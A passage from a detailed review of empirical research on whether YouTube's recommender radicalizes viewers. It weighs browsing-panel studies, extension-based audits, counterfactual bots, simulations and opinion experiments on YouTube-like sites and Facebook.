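The blog post was a reply to an early version of *Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022), which explains the same migration without assuming that anyone was converted. Munger and Phillips argue that many people wanted far-right video before YouTube had much of it, and they attribute this demand to causes such as unemployment, isolation and distrust of established institutions. YouTube then made such video easy to supply. One person with a webcam could make an hour of political video in about an hour, and could earn money from advertising, donations during live broadcasts and monthly contributions on sites such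 as Patreon, where the psychologist Jordan Peterson made over $33,000 a month. In this account, the recommender mainly helps people find what they already want.

Some YouTube users who moved from milder channels to alt-right ones may have held alt-right views all along. Similarly, if a vegan restaurant opens in a town whose only meatless restaurant is vegetarian, some regulars will switch because they had always wanted vegan food. An observer who records only who eats where will see people moving to a stricter diet, even though their preferences haven't changed. In the data of Ribeiro and colleagues, alt-right channels published 958 videos in 2015 and 5,843 in 2018, so a sympathizer in the earlier years had little to comment on.

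Munger and Phillips supported their account with data on 35 right-wing channels. Views of alt-right and alt-lite videos fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though the channels were uploading more. Over the same period, conservative channels with closer ties to established media, such as Ben Shapiro's, held steady or grew. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had settled for extreme channels because little else on YouTube was right-wing, and left once they had a better match. The fall began well before YouTube's January 2019 change, so that change can't have caused it.

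Newer videos have had less time to collect views, which can make an audience seem to shrink, but the conservative videos had the same disadvantage and their audience didn't shrink. Ribeiro suspected that the fall came from YouTube's bans on large alt-right channels. Bans may account for some of it, since eight of the 54 channels that Munger and Phillips first identified had already disappeared. But their 2018 data still included James Allsup and Red Ice TV, two of the biggest alt-right channels, whose videos were gone by 2020. When the data were collected again in May 2020, old conservative videos had gained so many new views that the earlier trends were hard to make out.

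Even a real decline wouldn't show that the recommender had played no part. Munger and Phillips acknowledge that YouTube might have changed its recommendations earlier without announcing it, and that their trends "still allow for a large role of the recommendation system". They present their explanation, that the audience already existed, as a hypothesis that fits the trends.

Ribeiro replied that existing demand couldn't explain why people moved from milder to more extreme channels, and that the alt-right seemed to have found a place to draw in new people. But as the restaurant example suggests, both accounts predict this movement. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would have to know what people believed before they found the videos, and neither comments nor view counts record those beliefs.

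### Four years of browsing records

A browsing panel is a group of people who consent to have their web visits recorded. It includes people who never comment, and its records show what they do on other sites. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen. Its records cover 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube on a desktop computer between January 2016 and December 2019, and 21.4 million visits to videos.

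The researchers used lists from Ledwich and Zaitsev and from Ribeiro and colleagues to label 974 channels as far left, left, centre, "anti-woke", right or far right. The anti-woke category mostly combined the Intellectual Dark Web with critics of social-justice activism. About a fifth of the videos were no longer available when they looked them up, so they trained a classifier to guess the missing labels, partly from what people had watched and read just before and after. They had it label only the clearer cases, so their figures for each category are probably too low.

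Each month, the researchers grouped everyone who had watched at least a minute of these channels by what they mainly watched. The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after peaking at the end of 2016. But its members watched more, and far-right videos rose from 0.17% of all viewing time in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. Anti-woke videos rose from 0.31% to 1.02% over the same period. The anti-woke category included Joe Rogan, so whether YouTube's audience was becoming more radical depends partly on whether he counts as radical.

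Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the theory that anti-woke channels were a gateway to the far right. In an average month, 2% of the anti-woke group moved to the far-right group, while 6% of the far-right group moved the other way. But the anti-woke group was more than twice as large, so the numbers of people moving each way differed less than the percentages.

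To test for a drift towards extremes, the researchers divided each person's visits into sessions. A session ended when more than 60 minutes passed after a video, or more than 10 minutes after any other YouTube page, without another visit to YouTube. They then gave every video in a session a position from 0 to 1:

position = (place in the session − 1) / (number of videos in the session − 1)

The fifth video in a session of 21, for example, has a position of 4/20, or 0.2. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. If recommendations were pulling people to the right as they watched, these videos should have clustered near 1, the end of the session. Far-right videos also made up a smaller share of long sessions than of short ones.

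This is good evidence against radicalization within a single sitting, where autoplay is on and the videos get steadily more extreme. It is weaker evidence about slower change. Four in five sessions contained only one video, and sessions of four or fewer accounted for 55% of all videos watched, so there was often little or no chance for videos to become more extreme within a session. Someone whose homepage changed over six months of short visits could become a regular far-right viewer without any single session growing more extreme. Because the far-right group declined, this is unlikely to have happened to large numbers of people, but it could have happened to some while others left.

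### How viewers arrived

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also checked which page each person had visited immediately before a video.

| Page before the video | Far-right videos | Anti-woke videos | Left videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 38.6% | 40.1% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| YouTube channel page | 6.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Search | 6.4% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Website outside YouTube | 41.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% |
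| Other YouTube page | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

The researchers concluded that people were roughly twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere other than a previous video. But those other sources include the homepage, which consists largely of recommendations. If homepage arrivals are counted as recommendations, then recommendations could account for up to about 44% of visits to far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that some visits that seem to come from outside may also have started with a recommendation in another browser tab.

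Previous videos and the homepage together led to 44% of far-right views and 51% of left ones. If the recommender had been promoting the far right in particular, one would expect the far-right share to be the larger of the two. But the last click before a view doesn't always show how the viewer first found the channel. A viewer may discover a channel through a recommendation and then return to it for years through bookmarks and links.

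Outside YouTube, the far-right group was three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites, and the anti-woke group was 2.2 times as likely. This is consistent with people bringing their politics to YouTube, but also with people acquiring their politics there and then looking for more on other sites, because the comparison doesn't establish which came first.

The researchers acknowledged a more basic gap in the panel data, which recorded the pages people visited but not the recommendations they saw there. Someone who watched no far-right videos might have ignored a hundred recommendations for them or never received one.

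### Recording what people saw and what they chose

Chen and colleagues used a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube page participants visited, including the recommendations beside the video. The survey company YouGov recruited 1,181 Americans to install it, and the study ran from July to December 2020. The researchers combined several existing lists into 322 "alternative" channels and 290 "extremist" ones. The alternative list included Joe Rogan, who accounted for 26% of the time people spent on alternative channels, and the extremist list included the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke.

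Most participants never watched a video from an alternative or extremist channel. Over the study period, 15.4% watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% at least one from an extremist channel, compared with 43.5% for mainstream news channels. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of all the time spent on extremist channels.

YouTube very rarely recommended alternative or extremist videos to people watching mainstream news or ordinary channels. When people were already watching an extremist video, 54% of the recommendations they saw and 74% of those they followed were for alternative or extremist videos. These results give some support to both halves of the critics' argument. YouTube recommended many similar videos to people watching extremist ones, which makes this a content rabbit hole, and those viewers chose such videos more often than they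 would have by clicking at random.

People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of all views of extremist videos. People who watched extremist videos without subscribing to any extremist channel spent an average of 0.04 minutes a week on them, or about two and a half seconds.

### Counting rabbit holes in four steps

Chen and colleagues used a strict definition of a rabbit hole with four conditions, which they applied one at a time. The table shows what remained after each condition.

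| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

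The first row includes people who went from one extremist video to the next. The second condition removes them, and the third and fourth remove people who had already shown interest by subscribing.

The two figures in the last row describe the same events but give very different impressions. The participants visited about 1.1 million videos, so 0.01% is only around a hundred visits, but the total includes every music video and cookery lesson, so anything political would look small. The 3.0% of participants is about one person in 33, over a typical period of about four and a half months. For rabbit holes that ended at an extremist channel, the figures were 0.002% of visits and 1.0% of participants. Since 6.1% of participants saw any extremist video, about one in six of those viewers went down at least one of these rabbit holes.

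Under this definition, a single click on a recommendation can count as a rabbit hole. The viewer doesn't have to watch a series of increasingly extreme videos, as Tufekci described, or even finish the recommended one. But the definition excludes some people YouTube may have influenced earlier. If YouTube had led a viewer to extremist channels in 2018 and the viewer had then subscribed, that viewer could no longer have a rabbit hole ending at an extremist channel in 2020. Chen and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds. The figures estimate how often YouTube's 2020 system introduced people to these channels.

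### Which came first

Chen and colleagues could also test part of the supply-and-demand account, because 851 of their participants had answered questions about their attitudes in a survey in late 2018. One set of questions measured hostile sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, asking, for example, whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. With other characteristics held constant, the model predicted that someone at the bottom of the scale would watch about 5 seconds of extremist videos a week in 2020, and someone at the top 51 minutes. The 51-minute estimate is rough, with an interval from 7 minutes to almost 6 hours, but hostile sexism was clearly associated with watching extremist channels, and just as clearly with watching alternative ones. There was no association for mainstream news.

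Racial resentment also predicted viewing when the researchers tested it alone, but not once they accounted for hostile sexism. The two attitudes were so closely correlated in the sample that it is hard to say which mattered more.

These people held their attitudes about two years before the researchers saw them watching the videos, as one would expect if demand came first. But they could have been using YouTube for a decade before the survey. A man who scored high on hostile sexism in 2018 may have looked for channels that agreed with him, or he may have learned those views from videos YouTube recommended in 2016. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about cause. The participants' attitudes changed little between 2018 and 2020, so the later videos probably weren't transforming many people. The study is fairly strong evidence about who was watching extremist channels in 2020,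 but weak evidence about how they came to want them.

### Who the panels missed

Both panels recorded only desktop browsing. According to Google figures that Munger and Phillips cite, 60% of YouTube viewing took place on mobile devices in January 2018. People may watch differently on a phone, where letting the next video play is easier than typing a search, but neither study had the data to test this.

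The people of most interest were the least willing to take part. YouGov surveyed 2,000 people from a national sample, and 778 of them installed Chen and colleagues' extension. It also surveyed 1,000 people chosen for high racial resentment and sexism, and only 97 of them did. Statistical weights can correct for having too few resentful people, but not for differences between those who accept monitoring and those who refuse it. Someone deeply involved in white nationalism would presumably refuse. With so few heavy viewers in the sample, a few refusals could have changed the 80% figure considerably.

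Larger or more willing panels would still lack a counterfactual. The records don't show whether a participant who followed a recommendation to an extremist video would have found it through a search the next day, or whether one who arrived through a subscription would have subscribed without some earlier recommendation. The recommender may also affect which videos get made. Munger (2024), in *The YouTube Apparatus*, makes audience measurement the central mechanism of the supply-and-demand framework. Creators see likes and view counts for everything they publish, so if recommendations bring more views to angrier videos, creators have a reason to make more of them. Even viewers who ignore recommendations would then have a different selection to choose from.

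Researchers can close part of this gap by comparing a real viewer with an automated account that has the same history but makes no choices of its own, as some of the Nielsen study's team later did.

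## Audits that use real users or their viewing histories

Sock-puppet audits use invented viewing histories. Browsing panels record what real people watch, but not what they would have watched under other conditions. Two research teams designed audits to avoid both problems. One team asked real users to stop choosing their own videos for 20 clicks. The other had automated accounts copy real people's viewing histories and then follow recommendations.

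### Clicking by rule on a real account

*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,639 American YouTube users in the autumn of 2020. Participants logged in to their own accounts and installed a browser extension that saved the recommendations they saw. Each began with a video that the researchers picked at random from a set of 24, which included non-political videos and political ones from left to right. Participants then moved from video to video by clicking on recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned them either to click on whichever recommendation they found most interesting (the "preference" condition) or to follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation (the "audit" condition).

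*Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the fixed-rule task in more detail. The team recruited participants through Facebook advertisements. Each participant made 20 clicks and saw about 20 recommendations per page. The extension recorded every click, so the researchers could remove people who ignored the rule.

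Someone who obeys the rule behaves like a puppet, but on an account with a real viewing history, real subscriptions and whatever YouTube has inferred about its owner. The audit condition shows what YouTube offers real accounts when their owners don't choose what to click. The difference between the two conditions shows what people's own choices add. Random assignment made people with strong political tastes equally likely to end up in either condition.

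To place videos on a political scale, the team used posts from 1,230 political communities on Reddit. They assumed, as Brookings explained, that a video shared in a conservative community was probably conservative. They then trained a language model to score other videos from their titles, tags and descriptions. Like the Twitter-based measure that Haroon and colleagues used for their puppets, this score reflects who likes a video rather than how extreme it is.

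### The effect of letting people choose

Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when people clicked according to their own preferences, but not when everyone clicked by rule. Brown and colleagues concluded that YouTube users were in mild echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour.

In both conditions, the ideology of the video a person was watching strongly predicted the ideology of the next recommendations. The last two videos mattered most, and the influence of earlier ones faded quickly. This pattern, a content rabbit hole, fits the finding by Chandio and colleagues that a single starting video mattered more than 32 training videos.

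The content rabbit hole also helps to explain the partisan gap. YouTube recommends videos similar to the one a user has just watched, so a Republican who clicks on a conservative video gets more conservative recommendations. The gap depends on both the user's choices and YouTube's response to them. The experiment shows that the gap doesn't appear when users have to click the recommendation in a set position instead of choosing for themselves. It doesn't show that the recommender contributes nothing, and Brown and colleagues note that the algorithm can reinforce what users appear to want.

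The study found no radicalization pathway on average. The range of recommendations narrowed as people followed them, but both Democrats and Republicans drifted towards moderately conservative content rather than the extreme of their own side. The study can't explain this drift. Brookings pointed out that YouTube's library may lean conservative, or the recommender may favour conservative videos. *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post about the study, adds that conservative videos may get more views, watch time or likes.

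An average can hide a few people with a very different experience. For a 2022 working paper, the team inspected the paths of 527 participants who had followed a set rule for choosing which recommendations to click. According to Brookings, 14 of them (about 3%) ended up with recommendations that were narrow in range and more extreme than 95% of all recommendations in the study. Chen and colleagues also found that 3.0% of participants went down a rabbit hole, but they counted people who had freely clicked on at least one rabbit-hole recommendation over several months, while the 14 had clicked by rule 20 times in a row.

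Brown and colleagues reached a different conclusion about echo chambers in the working paper. They wrote in its abstract that the algorithm itself pushed real users into mild ones, since liberals and conservatives got slightly different recommendations even when they followed a set rule for what to click. The 2026 article has three times as many participants, includes the preference condition, and compares Republicans with everyone else instead of liberals with conservatives. The gap is small in both versions, but the article attributes it to users instead of the algorithm, so it matters which version someone cites.

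### An exception for election fraud

Bisbee and colleagues used the fixed-rule task to study recommendations of videos related to election fraud. Between 29 October and 8 December 2020, they surveyed 361 participants about the presidential election and counted how many of these videos YouTube recommended to them. Participants least worried about fraudulent ballots got about 4 such recommendations out of roughly 410, and those most worried got about 12. Their clicks during the task can't explain the difference, because they were all following assigned rules. YouTube was presumably responding to something about their accounts, such as their viewing histories or subscriptions.

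This is compatible with the disappearance of the partisan gap, because eight videos out of 410 are 2% of the recommendations, too few to move an average ideology score much. An audit that averages over all topics can therefore miss a difference on one topic, and a few extra videos about a stolen election may matter more than many about tax policy.

The count included videos that rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud as well as videos that endorsed them. Among the videos the researchers labelled by hand, more refuted the claims than endorsed them, even among those recommended to the most worried participants. However, the researchers did the labelling after YouTube had removed many election-fraud videos in December 2020, so the share of endorsements may originally have been higher. Most participants were Democrats, so the sample contained relatively few of the people most likely to believe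 Trump.

The fixed-rule task is also a limited test of slow change. It lasted one session, and Bisbee and colleagues found that participants rarely watched any video for long. YouTube therefore had data on what they clicked but little on what they would keep watching. The preference condition was somewhat artificial too, since people at home can search for something else or stop watching.

### Bots that copy a real viewer

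Few heavy viewers of far-right videos will volunteer for a study like this, so Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, copied such viewers' histories from existing records. They started with a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers cut stretches of 120 consecutive videos from these people's records, which gave them 24,871 histories.

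They grouped the histories by the news people watched during the first 60 videos. About 66% were almost entirely centrist, and 1.12% were mostly far-right. From these groups they chose 125 "focal users", 32 centrist and 93 far-right (35 with low, 41 with medium and 17 with high far-right viewing). They ignored the last 60 videos when sorting the histories, because picking people whose later viewing was already known to be extreme would have exaggerated the results.

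For each focal user, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. The bots then did different things for another 60 videos:

- The control bot kept copying the real user.
- The "up next" bot always took the first video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked from the top 30 videos there.
- The "random homepage" bot picked from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

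The last three are counterfactual bots, which share a real person's history but then follow a fixed rule instead of that person's later choices. The researchers repeated the experiment two or three times for most focal users, because identical accounts can get different recommendations. They argue that the design has high ecological validity, meaning its conditions closely match the setting it is meant to describe. This is fair for the first 60 videos, which a real person watched, but less clear for the next 60, since few people take every recommendation.

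### Measuring preference as a gap

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave each channel a partisan score, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right. The average was 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores were spread, was 0.08. A video counted as far-right if its channel scored above 0.16. The researchers then calculated:

preference = experienced partisanship − algorithm-only partisanship

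The first term is the average score of the videos the control bot watched while copying the user, and the second is the average score of the videos a counterfactual bot watched. If the user's videos average 0.20 and the counterfactual bot's average 0.12, the preference is 0.08. A positive number means the user watched more right-wing content than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

For centrist users, the gaps were small. They grew with the amount of far-right content in a user's history, and were largest for the 17 heaviest viewers. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the gaps, with these results:

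| Bot's rule | Coefficient for preference | Interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

All three coefficients are positive, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues took as confirmation that recommendations have a moderating effect. But each coefficient is the model's intercept, so it is the gap predicted for someone whose first 60 videos included no centre, right or far-right ones, not the average gap among the people in the study.

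In the model, each far-right video in a user's history added about 0.003 to the gap for the "up next" bot, and each centre video subtracted about 0.001. By this estimate, someone with 20 far-right videos and no centre or right ones would have a gap of about 0.09, more than one standard deviation. Someone with 30 centre videos and no right or far-right ones would have a gap of about zero. The gap did not change as the bots went further along the trail, so the recommendations were not gradually becoming more extreme relative to the user's own viewing. But the model explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gaps, so it is a poor predictor of any particular viewer's gap.

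The researchers got similar results for far-left viewers. They also had bots subscribe to the three channels that each of the 17 heaviest far-right viewers visited most, and found much the same pattern.

They then looked at bursts of far-right viewing. The 2021 panel study by some of the same researchers had found that people who watched several far-right videos close together tended to watch more of them later, which the recommender could have caused. In the bot experiment, real users went on to watch more far-right content after a burst than the recommender offered to bots with the same burst in their history, and this gap widened as bursts grew from two to four far-right videos. This is good evidence that the recommender wasn't overreacting to a burst, although an outside event, such as a friend sending links, could explain the burst as well as a change in the user's taste could.

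### How quickly YouTube "forgets"

Critics have also complained that YouTube keeps recommending problematic videos to people who have lost interest in them. To test this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues selected 44 users with medium or high far-right viewing. For each user, one bot watched 120 videos from the user's history, while another watched the first 30 of those and then 90 from a centrist user's history.

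The switching bot's sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 videos. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but a few far-right videos still appeared there at the end of the experiment. When bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar recovered just as quickly, but the homepage took longer.

As in the audit by Srba and colleagues, the sidebar may have recovered quickly mostly because the video being watched had changed. The homepage is the better test, and there the effect of the far-right history lasted longer. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, so the same change over thirty videos could take an ordinary user weeks.

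*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) compares six ways of getting rid of an unwanted topic, including watching neutral videos, disliking videos and clicking "Not interested". None of them significantly reduced the topic's presence in the recommendations on video pages. This seems to contradict the sidebar result, but watching the topic had affected those pages less than the homepage, so there was less to remove. On the homepage, "Not interested" worked best, although nearly half of survey respondents didn't know about it.

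Platforms probably differ in how quickly their recommendations stop reflecting a user's past behaviour. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes an audit of several short-video services by AI agents modelled on interviews and real people's browsing. Some services were slower than others to respond when an agent changed its behaviour.

### Recommendations only versus no recommender

Hosseinmardi and colleagues criticize earlier studies for lacking the right counterfactual, which they describe as what a user would have viewed without algorithmic recommendations. Their own design doesn't show this either, because the counterfactual bots watched only recommendations and the control bot copied someone who had used YouTube with recommendations on.

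Suppose the videos a man watches average 0.20 on the partisan scale and his counterfactual bot's videos average 0.12. The table gives two possibilities for what he would have watched without a recommender.

| | Recommender makes him more extreme | Recommender makes him less extreme |
|---|---|---|
| What he watched | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| What the bot watched | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Preference, as the study defines it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
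| What he would have watched with no recommender | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Effect of having a recommender | +0.10 | −0.05 |

In the middle column, YouTube offers the user a mixture of videos and he picks the most extreme ones, which he would never have found by himself. In the right-hand column, he already knows his favourite far-right channels, and the recommendations lead him to other subjects. The bots would produce the same result in both cases.

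Calling the gap "preference" makes it easy to miss that what the man watched also depended on the recommendations he chose from, his subscriptions and links on other sites. In the preprint, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) called the gap the user's "experience", which is more accurate.

The copied history has a similar problem. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, point out that earlier recommendations shape a user's history, which then shapes later recommendations. What the study counts as a user's preference could therefore be the lasting effect of an earlier recommendation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that users' preferences are "exogenous", meaning that they come from outside the system. The problem affects any audit that replays people's past behaviour,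 including past conversations with a chatbot. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes, since nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system.

### Finding a better baseline

Simulations can include a world without a recommender because the researcher decides what everyone likes. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, gave each of 600 simulated users a utility, or degree of liking, for each of 600 items on five political topics. They then calculated what each user would choose from the whole catalogue:

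baseline share of a topic = (user's total utility for items on that topic) / (user's total utility for all items)

If the baseline share is 25% but half of what the user consumes is on that topic, the recommender has amplified it.

This is the simulation that Chandio and colleagues cited for its contrast between users who follow recommendations blindly and users who choose. Among blind followers who started with a far-right item, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, their consumption of the extreme topics never exceeded the baseline. In the simulation, a recommender could therefore lead a blind follower towards extreme content and still reduce how much of it people consumed overall. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof, because it shows that the right-hand column of the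 table is possible, but not that YouTube works that way. The model also assumes that recommendations never change what people like, and such changes are a large part of what worries critics.

Some real platforms let users switch to a feed without personalized ranking. Morosini and colleagues compared the two feeds on X, formerly Twitter, in November 2024, using 1,120 accounts run by AI agents. Each agent played one of 14 characters with fixed demographic details and political views. The algorithmic feed showed the agents more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed of accounts they followed.

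This comparison is closer to the one missing from the YouTube study. The researchers wrote the characters' tastes in advance, so the platform can't have shaped them. But the characters aren't real people, and the agents could follow accounts whose posts they came across, so the algorithm may have influenced the chronological feed too. X and YouTube are also different systems, so we can't use a result from one to determine which column of the table describes the other.

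### Who the moderating effect applies to

Three-quarters of the focal users in the bot experiment had far-right histories, although such histories made up only 1.12% of the sample. The researchers had to oversample them to have enough heavy viewers to study, and they weighted the results to correct for this. But the moderating effect came mostly from the far-right histories. The full sample contained 144 of these, from only 90 people, and the largest gaps came from 17 histories. For most YouTube users, following recommendations made little difference to how partisan their viewing was.

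The users with far-right histories had already found far-right content, so the relevant evidence on the original charge, that YouTube leads ordinary viewers there, is the small gap among the 32 centrist focal users. That gap counts against a large general pull to the right, but 32 users are too few to rule out an effect on a small share of viewers. If YouTube led 3% of centrist viewers to extreme content, a random sample of 32 would include none of them about 38% of the time.

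Viewing can also become less partisan without political viewing becoming more moderate. A cookery channel would presumably score close to zero, so a bot that switched from far-right commentary to recipes would look more moderate without watching any centrist politics. The scores are averages, so far-left and far-right videos could also cancel each other out.

The experiment shows that, on YouTube in early 2023, heavy viewers of far-right videos would on average have ended up with less partisan viewing if they had let the recommender choose every video. This is strong evidence against the claim that autoplay was leading these viewers to more partisan videos than they would otherwise have watched. It doesn't show that they would have watched more far-right content if YouTube had turned recommendations off.

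Press coverage went further than the study. Elizabeth Nolan Brown's 2024 article was headlined *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, but it quoted the study's co-author Manoel Ribeiro making the narrower point that someone randomly following the algorithm would probably consume less radical content than they usually do. The University of Pennsylvania's announcement, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People* by Reissman and Gardiner, presented the study as showing that the recommender has less influence on users' political views than people commonly believe, although the researchers measured only what bots watched and what YouTube recommended to them.

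## Experiments that measured changes in opinion

Automated accounts and browsing records show what YouTube recommended and what people watched, but not whether watching changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers have randomly assigned people different recommendations or feeds and then surveyed their political opinions. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference in opinion afterwards must come from the version people used.

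Experiments on an imitation of YouTube, and on Facebook and Instagram, found little or no change in political attitudes, but later experiments on X did find changes.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Researchers outside YouTube can't alter its recommendations, so Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), they reported four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans. The videos were about gun control in the first experiment and the minimum wage in the other three.

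In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the policy and came back about a week later to watch videos. The site played a "seed" video and then offered four of YouTube's recommendations for it. Participants picked one, watched at least 30 seconds of it, and picked again, up to five videos in all. Some participants got a balanced mix, with two recommendations on the same side as the video they had just watched and two on the other side, while others got a slanted mix of three and one. People who already leaned left or right on the policy started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with a liberal or conservative one chosen at random.

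The slanted mix led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. In one experiment, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer with the slanted mix, a large difference given that the average visit lasted 23 minutes.

Opinions hardly changed. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and compared the two mixes separately for liberals, conservatives and the two groups of moderates. Only two comparisons showed a significant change, both in the third experiment. Conservatives' scores rose by 0.03, and those of moderates who had started with a conservative video rose by 0.05. Among conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the largest shift compatible with the data was 0.04, the same as if 16% of them had moved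 one step to the right on every five-point question and the rest had not moved.

In those three experiments, the videos did not become more extreme, because YouTube's own recommendations didn't. For the fourth experiment, the researchers put together sequences of videos about the minimum wage that became more extreme, and compared them with sequences that stayed equally extreme throughout. Participants could not choose the videos. The increasingly extreme sequences had no additional effect on anyone's opinion, although moderates moved slightly towards whichever side they had watched.

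### What the YouTube experiments could detect

The slanted mix was a weaker intervention than it sounds. Its slant followed the last video watched, so a conservative who tried one liberal video then got three liberal recommendations. For someone who clicked at random, the share of videos watched from the starting side would have been only about 12 percentage points higher than with the balanced mix. Each participant made four choices, so 12 points is about half a video and 6 points is about a quarter. It is therefore not very surprising that the experiments found little effect on the opinions of committed liberals and conservatives, since they replaced only a quarter to a half of a video.

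A bigger difference in viewing did have an effect. Among moderates with the slanted mix, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. There was no clear difference with the balanced mix. Liu and colleagues take the effect of the starting video as evidence that their method could have detected an effect of the recommendations if there had been one. This inference is reasonable for effects of a similar size.

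Liu and colleagues also defend the length of the sessions. In comparable experiments published over a decade in the same journal, the median participant spent 101 seconds with the persuasive material, and many of those experiments found strong effects. But critics of YouTube were worried about months or years of viewing, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of long exposure. Their 2023 preprint, which covered three of the four experiments, was titled *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*. They added the qualification to the published title, which begins with "Short-term exposure".

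The experiments also can't rule out an effect on a small group of susceptible people. The first three could reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. If one participant in a hundred had switched from the most liberal answer on every question to the most conservative, the average would have moved by only 0.01, and the researchers would probably have missed it. Yet converting one in a hundred of YouTube's more than two billion users would be a disaster. The team looked for larger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but these may not be the traits that make someone easy to radicalize.

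The experiments were also limited to two ordinary policy questions, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to show people white nationalist or anti-vaccine videos. The recommendations weren't personalized, and they came from YouTube after its 2019 changes. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for sessions this long. They suspect that controlled experiments may never detect effects smaller than these experiments could.

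### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Longer experiments on real platforms usually need the platform's help. Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let a team of academics and its own researchers change the feeds of users who consented. The academics had the final say over the analysis, took no money from Meta for the work, and could publish whatever they found. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called the studies "rigorous" and "transparent" but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

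In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking in some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw almost 50% less uncivil content than the control group, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, polarization on the issues, or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other).

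*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which recruited 23,377 Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook showed half of them fewer posts from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. Like-minded sources made up 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. Sources with no clear leaning filled about three-fifths of the difference, and sources from the other side filled the rest.

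The researchers measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims about the election, and found no significant effect on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. They also tested 272 combinations of attitudes and subgroups, such as people with extreme views or poor digital skills, and found no significant effects.

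Removing reshared posts also had no detectable effect on polarization, in a third experiment that Iyer summarizes.

These results are good evidence that showing Facebook users fewer like-minded posts in late 2020 would not have made them noticeably less polarized, but weaker evidence that such posts had never polarized anyone. Nyhan and colleagues point out that they decreased exposure, for ethical reasons, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect. Many participants had also been using Facebook for years, and three months with a different feed might not undo any earlier effects.

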